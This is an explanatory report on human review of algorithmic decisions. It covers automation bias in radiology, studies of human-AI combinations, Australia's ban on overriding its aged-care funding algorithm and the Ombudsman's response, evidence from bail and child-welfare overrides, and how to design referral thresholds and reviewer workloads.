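A skilled reviewer may gain nothing from good software if she combines its output with her own judgement incorrectly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They saw some X-rays with no other information and others with an AI prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had learned from about 250,000 X-rays but did not use clinical histories. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

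The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but on average they became no more accurate. Clinical histories, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%.

On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they were confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had confidently ruled out a condition.

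Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Suppose a housing officer starts with no idea whether a claim is valid, so the odds that it is invalid are 1 to 1. She reads the payroll records and raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The software used only the same records and also gives 75%. If both drew the same information from them, the software's score adds nothing and she should stay at 75%. If she treats the score as separate evidence, she multiplies her odds by 3 again and gets 9 to 1, or 90%.

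The radiologists' other mistake would only partly offset this. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a person's final judgement is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from her own reading)

Someone who combines the two correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to her own reading. A *b* above 1 is automation bias, and the researchers call a *b* below 1 *automation neglect*. If the officer treats the score as separate evidence but gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5), her odds are 3 × √3, or about 5.2 to 1, a probability of 84%, which is still well above the correct 75%.

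This helps explain why some studies find that people rely on software too much and others find that they rely on it too little. The officer gives the score less weight than independent evidence would deserve, yet it still changes her judgment too much because she has already counted the evidence behind it. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone would still leave a person better off with the AI than without it, but double counting can leave her worse off.

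The study used an algorithm from 2019, and newer ones may be more accurate, but greater accuracy alone would not teach radiologists which part of a prediction is new to them. Paying some radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Attention and practice

A reviewer may also miss an error because she is no longer looking for one. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias was well documented in aviation long before today's AI, and that researchers often understand it as a lack or misdirection of attention. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey made this argument in a 2010 review. People with several tasks tend to give less attention to a machine that has proved reliable and more to whatever seems to need it.

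This is partly a sensible use of time. An officer who reads 20 files a day will see about one wrong decision a day if the software gets 5% wrong, but only one a week if it gets 1% wrong. After months in which nearly every check confirms the software's answer, she has little reason to expect an error in the next file. If she catches a smaller share of errors as a result, she must also reverse fewer right decisions for her review to correct more errors than it introduces. At 10 errors per 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who catches 30% of them instead of 60% must reverse fewer than about 0.3% of the right decisions.

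In-Mind cites research suggesting that people find it harder to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as AI systems become more advanced. A reviewer can easily notice an extra zero on a payslip, but might need an hour of telephone calls to disprove a plausible estimate of someone's income.

Recht warns that people who defer to software can lose their expertise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who seldom runs the process by hand loses the skill she needs to take over, and the machine often fails in unusually difficult situations. At the housing agency, new officers might never learn to assess a claim from scratch.

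Bainbridge's account is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about industrial work rather than a controlled comparison. The skill loss it describes would take months or years to appear, so an afternoon's experiment cannot confirm or refute it.

### Why the results conflict

Researchers disagree partly because they compare reviewers with different things. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that researchers can compare results from different tasks.

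People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on this scale. But in the same experiments, they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The first comparison is relevant to an agency whose officers currently decide without software. An agency considering adding a reviewer to a working automated system needs to know whether the reviewer improves on the software alone.

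The answer depends heavily on who is better at the task to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination was worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which had the same design and equally accurate software:

| Task | Software alone | People alone | People with software |
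|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust themselves. A calculation with In-Mind's imaginary medical tool, DocBot, shows why this matters. DocBot is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%. Suppose both make yes-or-no diagnoses for the same 1,000 cases and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 260 cases, with DocBot right in 180 and the doctor in 80. If she always follows her own view, accuracy stays at 80% and DocBot contributes nothing. She improves on DocBot only if she is right more often than wrong when she overrides it.

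Chance may explain part of the shortfall in the pooled results. Researchers compared the combination of human and algorithm with whichever scored better alone, and luck will sometimes have raised that score. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and about 85% came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text, the combination appeared to do better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

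Feedback may also help explain the differences. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the 74 papers behind this meta-analysis. Participants typically had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included groups that received such feedback.

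Feedback seemed to matter most when people also saw an explanation of the AI's output. Groups with explanations but no feedback did 0.31 worse than the better of people or AI alone. Groups with both appeared to do 0.30 better, though the uncertainty range includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations made no significant difference on average and suggested that researchers pay them less attention. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations help when people can learn from results whether to believe them.

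None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the groups that received it may have differed in other ways. Some evidence also suggests that relying on experience alone is not enough. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

People in many jobs that involve checking software's output get little feedback. A radiologist might find out later what happened to a patient, but a housing officer who approves a wrongful refusal may hear nothing more unless the claimant appeals. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also complained that they could not tell how well they or the model had done.

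Together, the experiments suggest that reviewers are most likely to catch mistakes when they are better at the task than the software, have information it lacks, and learn how their decisions turned out. Agencies often introduce software in the opposite situation, when they expect it to outperform their staff on the data it has.

### What the experiments leave out

The Greek experiment shows the limits of a short written scenario, or *vignette*. Every suggested mark was wrong, so the researchers could measure how well teachers corrected errors but not how often they would have changed correct marks to wrong ones, which is the other rate in the opening calculation. The teachers also had a list of which answers were right, as much time as they wanted and only one exercise to mark. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that in real work, uncertainty, time pressure and fatigue could make people either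 rely on AI more or judge more independently.

Experiments may also understate what reviewers can contribute. An officer can telephone an employer or ask a claimant for a missing payslip, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had only the table of characteristics that the models had used. In interviews, they said their strength lay in assessing a person's particular situation and qualities that are hard to put in a table. They may overestimate this ability, but the experiment gave them no chance to use it. The radiologists did better with clinical histories, which suggests that extra information of this kind can help.

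Employers also influence real reviewers. The 13 professionals who took part in interviews and workshops saw themselves as representing their company and put its interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Participants in an experiment have no manager pressing them to finish cases by a deadline. Records of what officials do when an agency lets them overrule its software can help show how reviewers act under such pressure, though these records have weaknesses of their own.

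Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove in practice because the correct outcome of many decisions is difficult or impossible to establish. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing questions with known answers, such as how many answers in an exercise are correct, but the conclusions may not apply to questions such as whether a family's hardship justifies an exception.

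### Trust without accuracy

In-Mind describes limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks of AI, but strong evidence that involving a human makes people more willing to see AI adopted. This greater willingness appears both among people affected by AI's decisions and among members of the public who imagine its future use.

People's reasons for this trust are mostly sensible. They may expect a doctor who reviews DocBot's treatment plans to catch its mistakes, consider their circumstances, explain the plan, change it if they object, and take responsibility if it goes wrong. But a hospital could advertise the doctor's involvement without making any of this possible. If she approves every plan, cannot explain how DocBot produced it, and has no authority to change it, patients will trust the hospital to do things it does not do.

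In-Mind combines findings from separate lines of research, on how people feel about AI and on how well reviewers perform, so the evidence does not show that human review generally raises trust while leaving accuracy unchanged. People who approve of oversight in the abstract might also change their minds after a reviewer wrongly refuses them, or as they become more familiar with AI. Still, the two findings together show that an agency cannot use public confidence to judge whether its reviewers reduce errors. Adding the reviewer from the opening example would raise the agency's errors from 50 to 67.5 per 1,000 decisions, yet claimants might trust it more.

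## What happens when officials may, or may not, overrule the algorithm?

Discretion, an official's authority to decide according to the circumstances of the case, helps some people and wrongs others. With it, a home care assessor can give more help to a woman whose husband has hurt his back and can no longer lift her, even though the form has no question about him. It also lets two assessors give different amounts of help to people with the same needs. If nobody may depart from the algorithm, such differences shrink, but the woman gets the same help as she would if her husband were healthy.

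Supporters and opponents of discretion both believe that similar cases should be treated alike, but they disagree about which facts make cases similar. Software compares people only on the facts it receives, so it treats the two households as the same, while an official who has visited both may see a difference. Her override makes treatment more equal only if that difference is real and relevant, and if her colleagues would have responded to it as she did.

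Australia's home-care system shows what can happen when a government takes away the power to override an algorithm. Records from American courts, employers and a child-protection hotline show how people use that power.

### How Australia sets home-care funding

On 1 November 2025, Australia launched Support at Home, a programme that pays for services such as cleaning, gardening and physiotherapy for older people. An assessor first interviews the applicant and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The IAT includes 11 established clinical tests, and the assessor uses the ones the case requires.

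An algorithm then works out the applicant's funding in three layers. Talking points in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describe them:

- what the person can do for herself
- how far she already gets the help she needs
- "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

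If a widow cannot cook, for instance, the first layer would reflect that, the second would reflect the dinners her daughter brings, and the third might reflect her failing memory. The result is one of eight funding levels, a place in a separate programme for people with simpler needs, or no ongoing help. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts level 1 at A$10,731 a year and level 8 at A$78,106. A one-level mistake changes the funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm sets the applicant's priority, which affects how long she waits.

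The aged-care news site HelloCare (2025) reported that the department insists the system is not artificial intelligence. In one of the released emails, an official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. But the official also explained that the published rules set out only the first two layers. They omitted the third layer's regression equations, which typically multiply each of a person's characteristics by a fixed weight and add up the results. A family could therefore read every published rule and still be unable to work out why their mother was at level 4.

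### Why the department removed the override

In May 2025, guidance still let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result. Just before the programme launched, the department issued a new edition of its manual. Assessors could now override the result only to recommend a move into residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. They could not move anyone from level 3 to level 4.

The software kept its override function, which prompts users for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the assessment organisations. Staff prepared answers to likely questions. In one, they ruled out overrides for First Nations people. In another, on whether the calculation would take hardship into account, they only described the three layers.

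The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing gave a legal reason for the change. The new Aged Care Act requires delegates, the officials who formally decide each applicant's level, to follow criteria set out in the rules. The department says these criteria do not allow any ongoing level other than the one the algorithm produces. One person collects the facts and another issues the decision, but neither is a human checkpoint because neither can change the level. Delegates can ask for an error in an assessment to be corrected within 42 days. An applicant who disagrees with the decision has 28 days to request a review.

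The other reason, and a serious one, was consistency, so that people with similar characteristics and needs get the same funding. An assessor sees one person at home, not the queue of people waiting, and will probably find it easier to raise a struggling person's level than to lower it. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), put the queue at about 113,150 people awaiting assessment in October 2025. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages at the end of June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Moving a tenth of them up one level would cost roughly A$210 million to A$780 million a year. In Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*, the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, defends the reforms by saying that the previous system allocated A$4 billion incorrectly.

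But some of that extra money would go to people who need it, and the waits had causes besides a lack of funds. The MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, which Rae attributed to providers' limited capacity.

Locking the result also leaves much of the inconsistency in place, because assessors still have to judge how well someone dresses herself or manages her medicines, and two of them may enter different answers for the same person. An assessor who expects the level to come out too low may be tempted to make the applicant sound frailer than she is. That would in effect be an override, and worse than an open one, because nobody would record the reason and the department could not learn from it.

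A strict rule is easier to defend if someone has shown that it usually gives the right result. In its talking points, the department relied on 22,002 assessments from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. These supplied data for building the algorithm, which is different from testing the funding levels it produces. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the data for the department, mainly judged whether they were fit for building a system that would at first run alongside human funding decisions. It advised running such systems for a time without affecting anyone's funding. Its remit did not include judging whether this system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

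Taylor Fry also found that fewer than 3% of participants completed the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. Few took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors of the tests' importance.

*Hindustan Times* describes a better test, in which researchers would assess many people, see what care they turned out to need, and check whether the services they received led to good results. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a given set of answers called for. Errors in the 11 clinical tests do not necessarily compound when the tool combines them, although the article says they do, because unrelated errors can partly cancel out. The greater danger is an error that pushes several answers the same way, as when a proud applicant plays down her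 difficulties.

### What the reviews can and cannot show

By late March 2026, about 800 people had formally asked for a review. The Older Persons Advocacy Network reported a 50% rise in requests for information and advocacy. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

Aged Care Guide reported one count of 541 requests for review. Officials affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Officials therefore changed the decision in 24% of all requests, or 59% excluding those that were withdrawn or had no legal standing.

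Neither percentage is the algorithm's error rate, because people who think their funding is too low have a reason to request a review, while those with too much have a reason not to. As with any appeal, knowledge and confidence also affect who asks. Some of the 215 who withdrew may have given up, and others may have resolved the problem another way.

The same counts could come from a good tool or a very poor one. Suppose the tool had assessed 100,000 people and given 1,000 of them too little. If 132 of these asked for a review and won, and 92 of the others asked and lost, the counts would be the same as they are now. They would also be the same if the tool had given 20,000 people too little but only 132 of them had asked. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to reassess a random sample that included people who never asked for a review.

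A changed decision does not necessarily mean the formula was wrong, either. The rules prescribe the level for each set of answers, so a reviewer may have changed the level because the assessor entered something incorrectly or the applicant's family supplied new information. The difference hardly matters to the applicant, but it determines whether the formula or the interview needs to be fixed.

### The Ombudsman's findings and the government's reply

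In September 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) told agencies they needed to be willing to check automated decisions. In April 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation of the IAT. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people. Anderson published his 104-page report on 26 October 2026.

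EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports Ombudsman Anderson's conclusion that assessors have no legal authority to replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate. He found that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. Anderson also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations, on explaining automated decisions and on having a body to audit them.

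The department had pointed to the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 completed in 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This helps to reconcile the department's account with evidence at a Senate hearing, reported by *Aged Care Guide*, that the algorithm was never trialled before launch. The department had trialled the questions, but not the combination of algorithm, rules and ban on overrides that took effect in November.

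Supervision of the assessors was also weak. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the department had not enforced quality controls in its contracts or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) adds that the department made too little use of complaints to detect problems. One family had complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a 10-to-11-month wait. Orange City Life quotes Anderson's conclusion that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent".

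*Orange City Life* also reports that many of the algorithm's results were inappropriate. The investigation could not establish how many because it did not test whether the results were clinically correct. Its findings support the conclusion that nobody has shown the algorithm to be reliable enough to go without an override, but they do not show how often one would be needed.

Anderson made ten recommendations. He wanted Parliament to let delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also called for an independent clinical evaluation, a review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to appeal, and stronger audits.

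The department only "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to a narrower procedure, announced in July, that lets assessors refer complex cases to the department. Anderson doubted that this was enough. Ministers said they would consider his report carefully. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. The government also announced an independent review of how the system sets levels and priorities, and expects to publish the findings in the first half of 2027. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027.

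Parliament has pressed for more. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would let assessors change a result that is inaccurate in their clinical judgement, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek reassessment. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, states that the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. In November 2026 a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law, one of 19 recommendations in an interim report on Support at Home.

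Under both the referral procedure and the January route, someone other than the person who met the applicant makes the decision. That should make exceptions more uniform, since fewer people will grant them. But a busy assessor may not refer a case if the paperwork is long and the answer is usually no, and a frail applicant may be left waiting. Ruston's bill avoids this delay by relying on the assessor's judgement. Whether that is justified depends on how well people override algorithms in practice.

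### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from the family's public records. For the highest scores, the default was to investigate, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

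Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied these decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). For a time, some of the model's inputs were miscalculated, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers could calculate the correct scores and compare them with the ones staff saw.

Suppose the fault gave a family a score of 16 instead of 8. If staff simply followed the displayed score, they would investigate that family as often as any other with a 16. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Staff decisions had moved closer to the tool's scores after the county introduced it, so staff had not been ignoring the tool.

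The staff heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history themselves, so a wrong input to the model did not affect all the information they had.

The researchers treated the recalculated score as the better estimate of risk. That is reasonable for detecting a computing fault, but the recalculated score is still only the model's prediction. The study therefore shows that staff resisted miscalculated scores, but not that they were right when they overrode correctly calculated ones.

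In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared four years of decisions at the same hotline with those the algorithm alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation was 9% with human decisions and would have been 20% without them. The effect on accuracy was less clear. The comparison is partly artificial because the county never intended the score alone to decide every case.

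### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, gives a much less favorable account of judges in a large American city. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendations.

Those overrides are hard to evaluate because some of the evidence is missing. If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice, researchers can see whether the person misses court or is arrested again, but they can't see what someone detained against its advice would have done if released.

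The researchers filled this gap by using the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges. Judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released more of them than others. Suppose two judges each see 100 such defendants. One releases 60, of whom 9 (15%) get into trouble, and the other releases 80, of whom 14 (17.5%) do. If the rate keeps rising this way, a judge who released all 100 would see about 20 get into trouble. So about 11 of the first judge's 40 detained defendants would have got into trouble if released, as would about 6 of the second judge's 20.

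If a third judge also releases 80 people and 16 of them get into trouble, then by the same calculation only 4 of the 20 she detained would have done so. That is 20%, the same rate as in the whole group, so she did no better than if she had picked the 20 at random. Researchers can use similar estimates to work out how an algorithm would have done if it had detained the same number of people.

On this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

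The estimates depend on the trend continuing to a release rate that no judge reached, and they count only misconduct before trial. A judge may have had another reason to release someone, such as a sick child at home. Even so, it is hard to see why most judges would pick people no better than chance if they had useful private knowledge.

Private employers have had similar results. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still hire someone with a worse test result over someone with a better one. Those who did so more often ended up with workers who left sooner. How long a worker stays is a narrow measure of a good hire, but turnover was high in these jobs, so managers had good reason to care about it.

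### The same score, but a different decision

An official who makes few mistakes might still use her discretion more generously for some groups than for others. Alex Albright looked for this in Kentucky bail decisions in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). A 2011 state law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could override the default.

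Albright compared Black and white defendants who had the same risk level and faced similar charges. Judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Differences between counties also widened the racial gap in Kentucky, as Arvind Narayanan has pointed out, but they alone do not explain this pattern.

Her method can identify inconsistent treatment without anyone knowing the right decision. If two similar defendants have the same score and only one gets the default, they have been treated inconsistently. The method's weakness is that the judges may have seen relevant differences that the data do not record. Those differences could explain the gap only if they counted against Black defendants more often.

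Overrides thus widened a racial gap in Kentucky but narrowed one in Allegheny County. Hotline staff there told Cheng and colleagues that they looked at a family's whole situation and corrected for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations. Judges in a hurry may instead rely on impressions. The starting points also differed, since overriding the default in Kentucky usually meant treating the defendant more harshly.

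Officials sometimes override an algorithm because they care about something it was not built to predict. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing were systematically more lenient towards young defendants than the scores suggested. Young people do reoffend more, so the judges' decisions looked like poor predictions. But many people think that youth makes someone less blameworthy, and a prediction of reoffending does not account for that.

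### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

An override is most likely to help when an official knows a specific fact that the algorithm lacks or has wrong, such as "Her husband can no longer lift her," and can check it. Meehl's broken leg is an example, and the staff in Allegheny County were in this position. An official who has the same facts as the algorithm but weighs them differently is likely to do worse, as most of the bail judges did. A reason like "She seems more like a level 5" usually reflects this kind of reweighing.

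The first kind is also easier to reconcile with consistency, because officials can apply a fact to later cases but not an unexplained impression. A colleague can confirm that the husband has hurt his back, then give the same help to the next applicant in that situation. If the fact keeps coming up, the department can add a question about it to the form.

Overrides that express a value need different treatment. If youth should count in a defendant's favour, it should count before every judge, so it should be written into the rule. Until someone changes the rule, individual leniency may be better than none, but whether a defendant benefits will depend on the judge.

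By these standards, Australia's ban looks too broad. An assessor who visits someone's home can notice an unsafe bathroom, an exhausted daughter or an empty fridge, so she is better placed than a judge with a file to find a fact that the algorithm has missed. The ban also deprives the department of her reasons for changing a result, which it could use to learn where the algorithm fails. But a right to change any level on clinical judgement alone would allow harmful overrides as well as useful ones, and the bail and hiring studies give little reason to assume that professional experience keeps the harmful ones rare.

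The independent review could find out which kind of override Australian assessors would make. It could ask assessors to record the level they would have chosen for a random sample of applicants, and why. A second assessor could then visit the same applicants without seeing the first assessor's choice or the algorithm's. If the second assessor tends to agree with the first when the first departed from the algorithm, the case for restoring the override becomes much stronger.

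## How should a human checkpoint be designed?

An agency that lets its officers overrule an algorithm still has to decide which cases the officers see, how long they get for each, what appears on their screens and what they can do about a mistake. A poor choice on any of these can leave officers with no real chance to overrule the algorithm.

### Which cases should go to a person?

The simplest rule sends people the cases in which the model is least sure. Let *k* be the model's confidence (the probability it gives that its answer is right), *L* the cost of a wrong decision, *h* the reviewer's error rate and *r* the cost of a review. If the software decides alone, the expected cost is (1 − *k*)*L*. If a reviewer decides, it is *hL* + *r*. The agency should therefore refer a case when

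(1 − *k*)*L* > *hL* + *r*

or, rearranged, when *k* is below 1 − *h* − *r*/*L*.

Suppose a wrong decision on housing benefit costs €2,000, reviewers get 10% of cases wrong, and a review costs €40. Referring a case then has an expected cost of €240, which is €40 for the review plus €200 for possible reviewer error. The agency should refer every case where the software's confidence is below 88%, because leaving those cases to the software has a higher expected cost. That cost is €400 at 80% confidence and €100 at 95%.

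Higher stakes raise this threshold only slightly. If a wrong decision costs €20,000, the threshold rises to just 89.8%, because a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time cannot improve on a model that is right more than 90% of the time. Expensive mistakes call for more accurate reviews. If two officers with more time could cut the error rate to 2% for €400 a case, it would be worth referring every case in which the model is less than 96% likely to be right.

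Some organisations refer cases to human reviewers based on stakes alone. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system that acts against suspicious accounts automatically, with people reviewing only those where a false alarm would do the most damage to a real business.

When reviewers are less accurate, a company can need to send them many more cases to reach the same reliability. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases people must review for a company's AI agents and reviewers together to reach a target level of reliability. Lowering the reviewers' assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raised the share of cases under review by an average of 23 percentage points. Of the 496 policies it examined at the 80% rate, 311 sent every case to a person, so the company would not really be deploying the agent.

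The cost rule, by contrast, sends fewer cases to less accurate reviewers. If the housing agency's reviewers are wrong 20% of the time, its threshold falls from 88% to 78% because each review is worth less. A fixed target requires more reviews because each one removes fewer errors. An agency with a fixed target and poor reviewers should improve its reviews or lower its ambitions for the software before giving those reviewers more work.

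The rule also requires the model's confidence scores to be calibrated, meaning that they match its actual accuracy. If the model is right in only 75% of the cases with a confidence score of 90%, the agency will leave those cases to the software at a true expected cost of €500 each, when a review would have cost €240.

Even a calibrated model makes confident mistakes. Of 1,000 decisions made at 95% confidence, about 50 will be wrong, and under the rule no person will review them. Some will be cases like the warehouse that closed last week. The agency should therefore also have officers check a random sample of the confident decisions. If they check 200 and find 10 wrong, the error rate among such decisions is probably between 3% and 9%.

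The EDPS recommends sampling decisions from different groups of people and checking more of them where risk is high or confidence is low. It warns that sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect. An agency can avoid this for the sampled cases by holding them until an officer has reviewed them, but cases outside the sample still go unchecked.

A confidence threshold also ignores what the reviewers are good at. *Predict Responsibly*, by David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel (2018), proposed *learning to defer*, which trains a model either to decide a case or to pass it to a person. The training data include past human decisions as well as the correct outcomes, so the model can learn where people tend to do better. If the agency's officers are very good with self-employed claimants but no better than the software with shift workers, such a system might refer a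 self-employed claimant at 90% confidence and keep a shift worker at 85%.

This requires many past cases with both an officer's decision and a reliable answer, which few agencies have. The officers may also change, and a system that has learned to rely on an experienced team will refer too many cases to its replacements. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) notes that researchers have developed versions that account for tired reviewers and limited staff.

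### Which tasks need no reviewer at all?

An agency can also divide the work within a case. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued for this in 2019. Their argument starts from the control problem, their term for how people who only watch a reliable system stop checking it. Both experts and novices do this, and training does little to prevent it.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that organisations should avoid creating such jobs. They would break a decision into smaller tasks and fully automate a task only if software is significantly better at it than people. Nobody should then have to monitor that task, and staff can give their full attention to the remaining ones. A weaker tool can still be useful if it draws on information that people lack, since people who know that a tool often fails are less likely to stop thinking for themselves, although that risk grows again as the tool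 improves.

One example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about 2 million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it was preparing to use software that would accept simple claims immediately and pass the rest to staff. The software could not decline a claim, so no applicant would be refused cover without a person looking at her case.

The fictional housing agency could copy this arrangement by paying low-scoring claims automatically and giving an officer the 950 claims a month that the model would refuse. Spending 20 minutes on each would take just over two full-time officers. Some ineligible claimants would still get money.

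The argument is weak where Zerilli and colleagues set the standard for letting software decide alone, because they treat "better than human" and "near perfect" as roughly the same threshold. Software can outperform people and still make many errors. DocBot, the imaginary diagnostic tool, is more accurate than its doctor but misdiagnoses 100 of every 1,000 patients. So even when nobody reviews each case, someone needs to measure the overall results.

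### How many reviewers are enough?

Suppose a national benefits agency refers 4,000 cases a week for human review and each takes 20 minutes to review properly. The reviews would take 1,333 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 38 people on a 35-hour week. If meetings, training and leave take up a fifth of their time, the agency needs about 48. Eight reviewers would have 4.2 minutes per case, even if they spent all 35 hours on reviews.

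Some real reviews are that short. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. Court staff typically spend about four minutes checking each one. That may be enough to confirm that a file contains the right documents, but it leaves no time to call an employer.

In the same work's simulation, participants had 10 minutes per case, and the software marked any requirement they had not reached by then as satisfied. This default kept the experiment manageable, but a working agency that used it would approve cases without a full review when it had too few staff. An unfinished review should go back into the queue instead.

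*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes four workshops with such a workload. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistakes the AI was likely to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. Some also preferred answers that were easy or enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors.

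An agency with only eight reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each of 840 cases and leave the other 3,160 to the software. Suppose the model is wrong in 30% of the referred cases and a careful reviewer in 10%. Careful review of 840 typical cases would then prevent 168 errors. Hurried review of all 4,000 would prevent more only if the hurried reviewers were wrong in less than 25.8% of cases. The agency could improve on this by choosing the 840 cases where the model is least sure, although some people who might have benefited from even a quick look would then get no human review.

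*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload per reviewer in advance and deciding what will happen when referrals exceed it. The system must then slow down, pause less important work or get more reviewers. This is a good rule because it makes the organisation deal with the excess. Without the rule, each reviewer quietly spends less time on every case.

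### What does the reviewer see, and when?

If the officer sees "refuse" before she opens the file, she may spend her 20 minutes looking for reasons to agree. One remedy is for her to record her own judgement first. The EDPS suggests this for non-urgent decisions, partly because it lets the agency see how often the software's output changes an officer's mind.

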